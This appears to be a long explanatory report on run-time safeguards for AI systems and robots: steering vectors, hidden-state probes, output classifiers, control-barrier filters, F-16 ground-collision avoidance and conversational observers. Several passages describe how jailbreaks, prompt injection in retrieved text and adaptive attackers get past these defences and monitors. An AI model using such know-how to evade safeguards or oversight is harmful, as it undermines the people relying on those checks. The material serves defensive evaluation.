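Developers add steering vectors to language models for many purposes, such as making a chatbot less likely to flatter its users. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether such vectors also affect safety. They made vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, which they did not choose for any link to refusal. They then sent harmful requests to six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, with and without the vectors.

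On plain harmful requests, a steering vector usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. When the requests included simple jailbreaks, steering often raised the rate by more than 30 points. The largest rise was 57 points and the largest fall was 50. A few vectors raised the rate sharply even without a jailbreak. Steering Qwen2.5-14B towards self-awareness raised its rate from 4% to 42%, and adding a simple jailbreak raised it to 80%.

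It was hard to predict from a trait's meaning whether steering towards it would make a model easier to attack. Steering towards sycophancy generally did, as one might expect, but steering towards coordinating with other AI systems made models harder to attack. Earlier research had shown that a model's refusals depend largely on one direction in its hidden state. Li and colleagues found that this explained the results, because a vector that points partly against that direction weakens refusals, whatever trait it was meant to promote.

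They measured the overlap by the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they match, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite. With one of the jailbreaks, the cosine explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models. In the largest model, the fitted line implies that a vector with a cosine of −0.2 adds about 39 points more to the attack success rate, per unit of steering strength, than a perpendicular vector. The difference is only 7 points in Llama-2-7B, and the smallest model showed no clear relationship.

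Removing the part of a vector that lies along the refusal direction consistently reduced the side effect. A developer could therefore check a new vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction before using it, although this would reveal only the harm that comes through that direction.

Other edits change refusals on purpose. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, used five steering methods to reduce over-refusal in four models. They set up every method to preserve refusals of harmful requests, usually by including such refusals in the training examples. The table gives safety scores out of 100, based on a separate classifier's harm ratings. Scores after steering are given as a range across the five methods.

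| Model | Plain harmful requests: before | After steering | With jailbreaks: before | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 87–98 | 55 | 25–36 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 88 | 85–93 | 60 | 42–55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95 | 87–96 | 92 | 77–84 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 92 | 96 | 60 | 44–50 |

Every method made every model easier to jailbreak, and Llama-3.1-8B lost about half its resistance. A developer who tested only plain harmful requests would have approved most of these edits. In most cases, the edits also preserved general knowledge and fluency, so the usual checks for side effects would have shown few problems.

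Goyal and Daumé looked at the hidden states to find out why. The states for harmful requests inside a jailbreak lay close to those for harmless requests. A vector that makes a model more willing to answer harmless requests therefore also makes it more willing to answer many disguised harmful ones. They suggest tuning the edit on jailbreaks, but warn that this may not help with new jailbreaks.

An output classifier cannot weaken a model's refusals in this way, because it does not change the hidden states. It can still misclassify unfamiliar text, but neither study tested an output classifier.

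Steering also works better for some behaviours than for others. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tried steering Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours and had a second language model score how clearly each answer showed the intended behaviour. The table gives average scores out of 100 for four of the five categories.

| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
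| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Roles, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition the model already has but cannot supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. That is plausible, but their ranking of which behaviors respond best to steering is uncertain, because when they varied the steering strength, roles and writing styles reached the highest peak scores, above personality traits.

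The steered answers were also much less relevant and coherent than the prompted ones. Their relevance to the question averaged 44 out of 100, compared with about 80 for prompting, and their coherence averaged 49, compared with about 88. These results may not apply to safety edits, because Bas and Novak steered the model towards misaligned behaviour, whereas a safety edit has to steer away from it. Earlier research that they cite found that models are often easier to steer in one direction than in the other.

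*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* tested whether an edit to a robot policy's hidden states still works when the camera changes. The policy, AwareVLN, sometimes writes out its reasoning before it chooses a move. It did so in 12% of decisions with its usual camera in simulation, but in only 3% with a lower, wide-angle camera like the real robot's. The researchers computed a steering vector from simulated runs by taking the average hidden state before reasoning and subtracting the average before a direct action. With the wide-angle camera, adding this vector at a strength of 2 raised the share to 90%, while random vectors did not raise it.

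An operator switched on this vector when the robot went wrong in the real navigation trials. The unsteered policy succeeded in 37.2% of those trials, and steering the failed runs raised the total to 74.4%, which includes the runs that needed no help. These percentages fit 43 trials, in which 16 runs succeeded unaided and 16 of the other 27 recovered with steering. The researchers report no comparison in which a failed run continued without steering, so some robots might have recovered anyway. The trials measured navigation success rather than safety.

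Overrides have had a more direct safety test with new inputs. *Intervention-Robust VLA* describes a real robot arm with a CBF filter built like the one in AEGIS. The researchers placed obstacles in the arm's path that were up to twice as wide as those in training, 30% taller, of a different kind, or in a new place. No filtered run had a collision, while the unfiltered policy never completed a task safely.

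This kind of filter measures each obstacle with a depth camera, so it needs no retraining for obstacles of a new size as long as the detector finds them. The perfect record in the real scenes still warrants some caution, because π0.5 with AEGIS had a collision in about 22% of simulated runs. Most of the real scenes had only one obstacle in the way, which may have made it easier to identify.

### New policies

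Developers have to refit a hidden-state edit whenever they change the model. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) shows what refitting involves for an edit that protects AI agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in a web page, email or other document that the agent will read. The edit subtracts a fixed direction from the hidden states of all retrieved text, which makes the agent less likely to follow instructions in that text.

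Russinovich fitted the edit to five models from five developers, with 8 to 106 billion parameters. Each model needed its own direction, layers and strength. For example, the edit acts at layers 12, 16 and 20 of gpt-oss-20b, but at layers 4, 28 and 36 of Gemma-4-31B. Russinovich normally accepted a direction only if subtracting it made the model follow fewer injected instructions, adding it made the model follow more, and the model could still do its work.

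Most candidates failed at some stage of the selection. Two distinguished attacks from ordinary text very well but did not change the model's behaviour, an example of a property that is observable but not controllable. The edit does not carry over to new models, but the same procedure can be used to fit a new edit for each one. The most recent fit took one day.

The same method can also have different side effects on different models. *TERM* (2026) compares its own defence with AlphaSteer, a steering method designed to leave harmless requests alone. AlphaSteer refused 4.4% of harmless prompts on Qwen2.5-7B, 8.8% on Llama-3.1-8B and 20.8% on Gemma-2-9B. TERM's defence refused fewer on all three models, but its rate was also highest on Gemma, at 5.2% compared with 1.2% on each of the other two.

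Output filters are easier to move from one language model to another. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak defences, classes all four answer filters it lists as transferable, but classes three of the four defences that act during the model's processing as specific to one model. The exception, SafeDecoding, changes the probabilities of output tokens.

A filter can wrap any policy that produces the same kind of output, as ReGuard did with three language models, but the policy may not still work well behind the filter. *Intervention-Robust VLA* tested this with two VLA models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5. The robot had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, and an obstacle always blocked the direct route.

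They trained each policy on 200 demonstrations of a task. The first 50 were ordinary demonstrations, in which the demonstrator took the direct route. The other 150 came from one of three sets. The ordinary set contained more demonstrations of the direct route. In the diverse set, the demonstrator took curved routes and routes to either side, with no obstacle in the way. In the avoidance set, the demonstrator moved over or around an obstacle. The table shows how often the robot finished the task without a collision, and each figure is based on 20 runs.

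| Policy and task | Ordinary, no filter | Ordinary, with filter | Diverse, with filter | Avoidance, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 0% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, drawer | 0% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 0% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 0% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The filter prevented every collision in these tests, whichever policy it was used with. Without the filter, π0.5 with ordinary training closed the drawer in 45% of runs, though always after a collision. With the filter, it closed the drawer in only 5%. Once the filter had pushed the arm off its usual route, the policy rarely recovered.

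Varied demonstrations solved much of this problem, and they require no knowledge of the filter. Even with only 50 extra demonstrations instead of 150, π0.5 safely delivered the sponge in 50% to 60% of runs, compared with 5% after ordinary training. Varied demonstrations of one task also helped with another. After training on 100 avoidance demonstrations of the sponge task and 100 ordinary demonstrations of the drawer task, π0.5 closed the drawer safely in 65% of runs.

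Varied training did not make the filter unnecessary, however. Without the filter, policies trained on the diverse set avoided collisions in 80% of runs with familiar obstacles and 50% of runs with unfamiliar ones. The policies trained on avoidance did worse, at 65% and 35%.

An engineer can therefore keep the same filter when changing the policy, but may have to train the new policy differently to keep the robot useful. The experiment covered two tabletop tasks on one robot and did not include a hidden-state edit. Nobody has shown whether varied demonstrations would also help a policy cope with edits.

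### New constraints

A new constraint is easiest to add to an override when an engineer can write it as a number or a region. To keep a robot out of a different part of a table, the engineer changes the position and size of the forbidden region in the function h. The engineer must then check that the robot starts inside the new safe set and that a safe command always exists, but no training is needed.

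Changing a rule about timing takes more computation. Suppose the valve on the 100-litre tank had to stay in each new position for five seconds instead of three. Up to 10 litres could then flow in before the valve closed, so the shield would have to forbid opening it above 89 litres instead of 93. After the engineer changed the rule, the program would have to solve the game again to find the new limit.

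With a hidden-state edit, a developer can easily change the limit on a property that the probe already reads. If the probe reads the gripper's height, the developer can set a new height limit by changing one number in the formula. For a new property, the developer needs a new probe or steering vector, although the data may be easy to collect. Bas and Novak made each vector from ten prompts, each paired with 20 questions.

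Predicting whether the new vector will work is harder. Across the 50 behaviours, the size of the difference between the positive and negative examples had effectively no correlation with how well steering worked (−0.05). Developers therefore have to test each new vector on the model's output, including its effect on jailbreaks.

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) presents a latent safety filter that accepts a new constraint as an image while the robot is in use. This is useful for constraints that are easier to show than to describe. For example, someone who doesn't want chocolates swept into one corner of a table can give the filter a picture of chocolates in that corner.

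Instead of using a classifier for one kind of failure, AnySafe measures how similar the present situation is to the user's image. The world model's encoder turns the image into a latent state z_c. A second network, the projector, extracts the features that matter for safety from both z_c and the present state z, and the program computes the cosine similarity between the results. The margin is then

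ℓ(z; z_c) = −similarity(z, z_c)

so a lower margin means that the scene looks more like the forbidden one.

As in other latent filters, the safety value V comes from futures that the world model predicts, but here it has to work for any image chosen as the failure. During training, Agrawal and colleagues therefore repeatedly picked a random image from the robot's recordings as the failure. As usual, the filter switches to its fallback when V at the predicted next state is at or below a threshold δ. If δ is −0.7, an action passes only if the fallback could then keep the similarity to the failure image below 0.7.

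The researchers used conformal prediction to set the threshold δ. They took pairs of images labelled as similar and chose δ so that the filter would recognise at least a set share of such pairs (90% for the robot arm). This guarantee covers the similarity score but not the errors in V. Changing δ makes the robot keep a larger or smaller distance from the forbidden outcome and does not require retraining the filter.

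In a car simulation, AnySafe was almost as accurate as a filter trained for one fixed region. Its accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe states, was 94.2% across 50 constraint images, compared with 96.5% for the fixed filter on its single region. When the car started in a state where escape was possible, AnySafe's fallback kept it safe 92.4% of the time, compared with 90.8% for the fixed filter. Without the projector, AnySafe's accuracy fell to 75.5%, because the world model's own measure of similarity did not match what mattered for safety.

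The researchers then replayed 30 recorded sweeps on a real arm. Each sweep pushed objects close to a forbidden region. With AnySafe, the objects came closer than the set distance in fewer than 2% of states. Three filters trained for three fixed regions did worse, because many of the new regions did not match any of the training regions. When one forbidden region lay between two of the training regions, none of the filters detected the danger.

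AnySafe is limited to images like those in the world model's training data. The projector also learned similarity from the positions of objects, using 300 labelled recordings. Given a picture of a broken chocolate, the filter would therefore probably only keep the chocolate out of the position shown. A new kind of harm would need new labels, as it would for a probe.

For a region on a table, rewriting a geometric rule gives a stronger guarantee than AnySafe if the robot can measure where the objects are. AnySafe is more useful when the robot cannot measure this or the user cannot write the rule. None of the hidden-state edits described so far can take a new constraint from an image, and Agrawal and colleagues did not compare their filter with a hidden-state edit.

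### Attackers

An attacker changes the input deliberately and may know which defence is in place. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, Mitra (2026) set out to compare an undefended model with four kinds of steering, on seven models and five types of attack. In November 2026, Mitra reported that errors in the evaluation code had left the results unsupported. The published success rates are therefore not evidence for or against any of the defences.

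A theoretical result in the same paper still stands. Some defences compare the hidden state at one layer with a reference set of harmless states and act only if it falls outside that set. Such a defence cannot detect an attack whose hidden state falls inside the set. This follows almost directly from the definition, but Goyal and Daumé found that disguised requests are close to harmless ones, which suggests that the result matters in practice. Adaptive attackers have evaded monitors that read hidden states.

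CounterSteer avoids this weakness by editing all retrieved text, so it has no detector to evade. Russinovich tested it against an attacker that adapted to each defence. CounterSteer cut the attacker's success rate from 67% to 17.5% on one model and from 73% to 18.8% on another. Among the filters that kept the agent useful, the best did hardly better than no defence. Two other defences matched CounterSteer, but one required fine-tuning the model and the other made the agent less useful and more expensive to run.

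With CounterSteer, the five models kept between 93% and 100% of their usefulness on ordinary tasks, though they lost more on some tasks that required reasoning about the retrieved text. An attacker who had the exact edit succeeded in at most 2 of 52 attempts. These results are better than BarrierSteer's against an adaptive attack on Gemma-2-9B, but the attacks and models differed too much for a fair comparison.

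CounterSteer was less effective when an attacker tried to change a detail, such as the recipient of a payment, rather than the agent's choice of tool. Russinovich found that a probe could read the model's decision about such a detail only when the model was writing it. By then, an edit to the retrieved text could have no further effect, and steering the model as it wrote the detail did not solve the problem either. Russinovich suggests checking where each detail came from. A program could do this before it runs the tool, which would make the check an output override.

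More evidence favours checking outputs. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) compares three defences on two models, against an attacker allowed ten attempts at each harmful behaviour. On both models, attacks succeeded least often against the defence that changed the prompt and also checked the answer. Most of its advantage over changing the prompt alone came from the output check, and it did not succeed by refusing more often.

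The attacker still succeeded 664 times against models with one of the three defences, compared with 366 times against the undefended models. If each defence faced as many attempts as the undefended models did, the attacker succeeded about 221 times per defence on average, roughly 40% fewer than with no defence.

The choice of safeguard can matter more than the number. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested seven safeguards separately against fluent hostile prompts, which succeeded about 74% of the time with no defence. A guard model, which blocks text it classifies as harmful, reduced the success rate to 3%. Five of the other six made no clear difference, so a developer could combine all five and gain little.

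The same study found that the language model grading the answers sometimes refused to grade them, mostly after successful attacks. Counting these refusals as safe answers can make any defence look better than it is. In this study, it would have lowered the measured attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each safeguard that did not block prompts.

Wen and colleagues tested SAFE-Dict, their hidden-state edit for robots, with hazardous instructions and jailbreaks, but the tests of filters on motor commands involved accidental obstacles. In principle, a filter with a valid CBF should still prevent collisions if a hostile instruction takes over the policy. However, an attacker who could make an obstacle disappear from the camera image might defeat the filter without tampering with the policy.

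## How systems in service are checked, and their record

The ground-collision system that saved the student pilot in 2016, usually called Auto GCAS, has flown on F-16s since late 2014. Engineers have tested it, and it has also operated in real emergencies.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes how Auto GCAS works. The system predicts the aircraft's path from its GPS position and altitude and compares that path with an onboard terrain map. If the path runs into the ground, the system first warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is on a safe path. The design resembles a Simplex architecture with one fixed backup manoeuvre and a human as the untrusted controller.

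Such a system could easily get in the way, because fighter pilots fly low and dive at targets on purpose. Shapiro lists three requirements in order of priority. First, the system must do no harm, meaning it must not cause a loss of control or exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot. Second, it must not interfere with low-level missions, ground attack, air combat or close formation flying. Third, it must prevent collisions.

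That order explains why the system waits so long. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system pulls up at the last instant that still avoids the ground, and the pilot can override it. Hobbs and colleagues report that the student's aircraft lost more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. At that speed, a system that acted one second earlier would interrupt a deliberate dive 900 feet higher.

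Because the system waits, it will miss some collisions. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of accidents in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Such accidents cause three quarters of F-16 fatalities. Neither the laboratory nor Lockheed Martin gives a figure for nuisance activations in service, so it is harder to judge how well the system meets the second requirement.

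In flight tests from 2009 to the autumn of 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure. If those pull-ups were a fair sample of real emergencies, the true failure rate would probably be below about one in 560. That is good evidence for a last-resort safeguard, but far from the one-in-a-billion standard of commercial aviation.

The system worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force nearly went without it because a misleading analysis of accidents led the programme to stop. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the analysis and found that it counted accidents without accounting for hours flown. After adding those hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical faults.

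The highest official count comes from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither gives a date for its total. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes continuing work to expand and upgrade the system but gives no newer number. Both totals already exceed the 10 lives that, according to Shapiro, the Air Force expected the system to save over the F-16's remaining service life.

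Counting a save requires a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. In 2016 the instructor saw the student's aircraft recover but did not know whether the system or the student had done it. The cockpit display recording showed that the system had. Lockheed Martin adds that the student woke during the pull-up and pulled harder. This case is convincing because impact was about four seconds away, but a case in which the pilot was only distracted would be harder to judge.

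A count of saves should also be reported with the number of crashes the system failed to prevent, which none of these sources gives. Mapes's complaint about missing denominators therefore also applies to the system's own record.

### What an assessor examines

Engineers call this approach run-time assurance. The standards body ASTM International sets out a method for aircraft in standard practice F3269. The method places a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions around a function that is too complex to certify by conventional means. An assessor examines these added parts and the inputs they depend on, and can leave the complex function unverified.

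Hobbs and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks that engineers built the system correctly, from validation, which checks that it was the right system to build. For Auto GCAS, verification includes checking that the pull-up clears the terrain, and validation includes checking that a pilot can still fly a low-level mission. A system could pass the first check and fail the second.

The monitor has to detect danger early enough, given the errors in its sensors and maps. The switch has to hand over control in time, even if the main controller has stopped responding. The backup has to work from every state in which it might take over, using only commands the machine can carry out. For the cart with a 2 m/s² brake, an assessor would want to know about wet floors. If water halves the braking, the cart needs 4.5 m to stop from 3 m/s instead of 2.25 m, and a monitor set for a dry floor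 would act too late.

Hobbs and colleagues see run-time assurance as a near-term route to certifying autonomous machines. It also lets engineers test new control software on real hardware without risking the hardware.

A hidden-state edit needs a different list.

| What to examine | What the developer has to show | What current methods can do |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | It reads the property correctly, including after an edit | Accuracy on held-out examples is a routine measure, but usually covers only unedited states |
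| Training data | The labels match the real hazard and cover the conditions of use | Reviewers can check labels, but have no agreed test of coverage |
| Layer | The edit comes before the decision is fixed and reaches the output | Activation patching can locate the decision for one model and a few tasks |
| Rest of the network | An edited state leads to safe behaviour | Proofs exist for very small networks; larger ones need tests of their output |
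| Model updates | Everything above still holds | The developer has to repeat the tests |

Only the probe has a test method that most researchers would readily accept, and even that method can give misleading results, as it did with LiSeCo's toxicity probes. For the other items, researchers have useful techniques, but none with the authority of an aviation standard.

The last row may be the most expensive, because a developer who releases a new model every few weeks would have to pay for the whole assessment each time. Auto GCAS, by contrast, doesn't need retesting when an F-16 pilot learns a new manoeuvre.

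### When the filter and the policy fail together

An override can pass its own assessment and still fail at the same moment as the policy it guards, for the same reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Suppose a robot's policy misses an obstacle in one scene out of 100, and so does the filter that can override it. If the two fail independently, both miss the obstacle in one scene out of 10,000. But if they share a camera, and glare on the lens causes half of each one's misses, both miss the obstacle in about one scene out of 200, or 50 times as often.

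A shared learned state can have the same effect. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey systems in which one model both predicts the future and chooses or scores actions. They warn that shared representations and data create common-mode failures in such systems. They add that the value of a world model's evaluation of a policy depends partly on how independent the model is of that policy.

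Their example is a robot approaching an obstacle that is hidden from view. The robot's internal state no longer represents the obstacle, so its world model predicts a clear path and the planner chooses it. A delay in carrying out the command may then leave too little time to stop. A filter that read the same internal state would also predict a clear path and approve the move.

More training on the task may not fix this. Wang and colleagues point out that two situations can be equivalent for predicting a reward but differ in something a safe choice depends on. This happened in the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues, where the planner's learned state no longer represented the block. A separate encoder solved most of the problem, but it relied on the same camera image, so a smear on the lens would have affected both the planner and the filter.

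Auto GCAS is better protected because it does not depend on what the pilot can see, so it works in cloud or darkness and when the pilot is unconscious. Its errors come from other sources, such as a wrong position or an outdated map, and a pilot looking out of the window might catch them. A household robot could get some of the same protection from a bumper or a laser rangefinder that feeds the filter directly. Neither would help with a metal fork in a blender, because the filter has to recognise the fork and will probably need a camera to do so.

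### Classifiers and probes in chatbots

Developers of large chatbots have published some figures on safeguards for real users. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one classifier that checks the user's prompt and another that checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Language models wrote the classifiers' training examples from a list of permitted and forbidden content, which Anthropic calls a constitution. The classifiers were meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are strategies that work on most harmful requests and so could help someone through a long project such as making a weapon.

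On a sample of real traffic, the classifiers raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. People hired to attack an earlier version spent an estimated 3,000 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak that gave answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. That version refused far more harmless requests, so the low refusal rate and the resistance to attackers were measured on different systems.

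The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), adds hidden-state probes, which need very little extra computation because they reuse numbers the model has already computed. Attackers had learned to disguise harmful answers so that they looked innocent by themselves, so the new classifier reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it. This takes more computation, and Anthropic made up for it by checking in two stages. The first stage uses little computation to screen all traffic, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more.

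Anthropic reports that the complete system uses one fortieth as much compute as its baseline classifier for whole exchanges, and that it refuses 0.05% of production traffic, or 500 requests per million. The first system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which would be 3,800 more per million requests. Neither figure is exactly a false-alarm rate, because some refused requests may have been harmful.

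Using two stages saves money because nearly all traffic is harmless. Suppose the full classifier adds 20% to the cost of an answer, and the first stage sends it 5% of exchanges. The average extra cost is then 1% plus the cost of the first stage. However, if the first stage lets a harmful exchange through, the second stage never examines it.

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026) deals with the misuse of the company's models for cyberattacks. The researchers found that probes trained on short inputs often failed on long ones. One reason is that averaging a probe's scores over every token dilutes strong signals in long inputs. If ten tokens score 5 and the rest score zero, the average is 0.5 for an input of 100 tokens but 0.005 for an input of 10,000. One of the new designs responds to the strongest signals instead of the average.

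Besides a better design, the probes needed varied training data to cope with other changes, such as long conversations and jailbreaks. Pairing a probe with a language model prompted to act as a classifier gave the best balance of accuracy and cost. Google drew on these findings for the probes it now runs in public versions of Gemini.

These probes are part of mixed filters, so a high score leads to a further check or a block and leaves the hidden states unchanged. Neither company's paper reports editing activations as a safeguard for its users. In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk for a day to an edited version of Claude, with one feature turned up so that it kept returning to the Golden Gate Bridge. This showed that a developer can run an edit in a live product, but the edit was a demonstration rather than a safeguard.

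The probes' success in service therefore supports reading hidden states more than changing them. A false alarm from a probe that only reads them means the user loses an answer or waits for a second check. If the probe also controls an edit, the model continues from a state it would not otherwise have reached, and the user may not be able to tell.

### Overrides in homes and schools

Some conversations need limits that have little to do with forbidden content. Researchers at Yale and Kyoto universities developed the Grounded Observer, which enforces such limits on robots that talk to people. In their 2026 paper on guardrails, Ramnauth and colleagues explain that a base language model proposes a reply, and a second program, the observer, scores it against a set of rules before the robot speaks. After a small violation, the robot may still give the reply, and the observer sends the base model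 advice for its next turn. After a larger violation, the base model has to propose another reply.

Each rule has a tolerance. In one example, a reply to a frustrated user needs an empathy score of at least 0.50. A reply that scores 0.47 passes with a tolerance of 0.05 but fails with a tolerance of 0.01. A reply that scores 0.21 fails either way. The designers can also supply a stock of safe replies for when the model keeps failing.

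The first application was small talk. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2024) found in *More than Chit-Chat* that language models told to chat casually gave long, detailed replies full of offers to help, and that the replies became longer and more specific as a conversation went on. The observer used simple checks to judge whether each reply was short, pleasant, general and relevant. For tone, a sentiment program scored each reply from −1 to 1, and the observer rejected anything at −0.75 or below.

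In 50 typed conversations, the observer let 106 of 250 replies (42.4%) through with advice for the next turn and sent 14 (5.6%) back for revision. The second figure understates how often replies broke the rules badly, because the researchers limited revisions to keep the conversation moving and decided partly at random when to require one. With the observer, replies were shorter, less specific and more coherent than the plain model's. The researchers then put both versions on a small tabletop robot and had 25 volunteers talk to each. Twenty-one volunteers were dissatisfied with the plain version's replies, and 23 described the observer's version with words such as "relevant" and "natural".

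In *A Robot-Assisted Approach to Small Talk Training for Adults with ASD*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2025) next had 25 autistic adults practise small talk with the robot at home for about a week each. No researcher entered the homes, and the robot ran by itself for 281 hours in total. The study counted the overrides in detail.

| Revision | Replies sent back | Share of all 9,870 replies | Most common reasons |
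|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6,415 | 65% | Too long, too specific |
| Second | 2,072 | 21% | Incoherent, too terse |
| Third | 98 | 1% | Length |

The observer therefore rejected about two out of three first attempts. The second row shows that some replies became so terse after its corrections that they no longer made sense. The researchers allowed at most three revisions to keep the robot's answers prompt, so a few faulty replies may have gone out.

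Nearly all of these overrides concerned style, so the 65% rate shows that the base model was poor at small talk, not that the rules prevented 6,415 harmful replies. The rules also did not cover some problems. When one man talked about feeding his cat, Cheddar, the robot started asking about cheeses, which confused and sometimes frustrated him. Eight other participants had similar difficulties. The robot's turns also grew longer over the week, despite the rule on length.

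Some of the most useful interventions at home kept the robot silent. A camera counted the people in the room, and a sound classifier distinguished live conversation from television. If the robot detected two or more people and live talk, it skipped the planned session, which a filter that only checked sentences could not have done. In their 2026 paper, Ramnauth and colleagues say this kind of inaction is often the most important safety behaviour.

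The participants seemed to benefit. They started 34% of conversations in their first session and 64% in their last, and eye contact rose from 24% of turns to 51%. But the study had no control group, and nobody used the robot at home with the observer switched off. Ramnauth and colleagues make no strong claim that the training worked, and the results cannot show how much the overrides contributed.

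The third application was in a public school, where a robot spent a month in a room for children too upset to stay in class. The children were in kindergarten through fifth grade, and some had diagnoses such as autism or post-traumatic stress disorder. The robot offered breathing exercises, drawing, storytelling and small talk. One observer kept each activity within its own rules, and another controlled when the robot started, ended or switched activities and when it stayed quiet.

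Most of the robot's lines came from templates, so the observers mainly controlled timing. They watched for long silences, repeated refusals and a child's fixation on one subject. Sometimes the robot had to interrupt, which an ordinary chatbot's rules would discourage. A friendly open question can help a calm child but make an overwhelmed child worse, so whether a sentence was acceptable could change from moment to moment. The 2026 paper describes this design but does not give the number of overrides in the school.

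Ramnauth and colleagues borrow the terms "safe set" and "forward invariance" from robotics, but they do not claim a formal guarantee for any of the three systems. The observer can enforce a rule only through what it can measure, and background noise, a blocked camera or a misread mood can make it fail without any sign. The rules may also be incomplete, because nobody can write down everything that makes a remark kind or tactless. The researchers present the deployments as proof that such a system can run among real people, but do not claim that they show it works better than the alternatives.

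These studies also used old language models, such as GPT-3.5 in the home robot. A newer model might need far fewer corrections for length. Ramnauth and colleagues expect the need for run-time limits to grow anyway, because a more capable model can do more things that someone may want to limit. The argument is reasonable, but these deployments do not test it.

### What a clean record can hide

Even a long record without failures is weak evidence about very rare ones. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion flight hours, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 600 F-16s, each flying 250 hours a year, would take 20,000 years to fly that many. For failure rates this low, assessors have to rely on the design and the proofs behind it, and use the service record mainly to find where the assumptions were wrong.

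Chatbots produce data much faster, but their failures are harder to see. Investigators will hear about an F-16 that hits the ground, but a harmful answer that a classifier misses looks like any other answer in the logs. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful and the classifier misses a fifth of those, two harmful answers get through in every million exchanges. Reviewers who read 10,000 exchanges at random would have about a 2% chance of finding at least one.

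Developers therefore pay people to attack their systems, as Anthropic did. Attackers find weaknesses much faster than developers would by checking a random sample, but their attacks don't measure how often real users exploit the same weaknesses.
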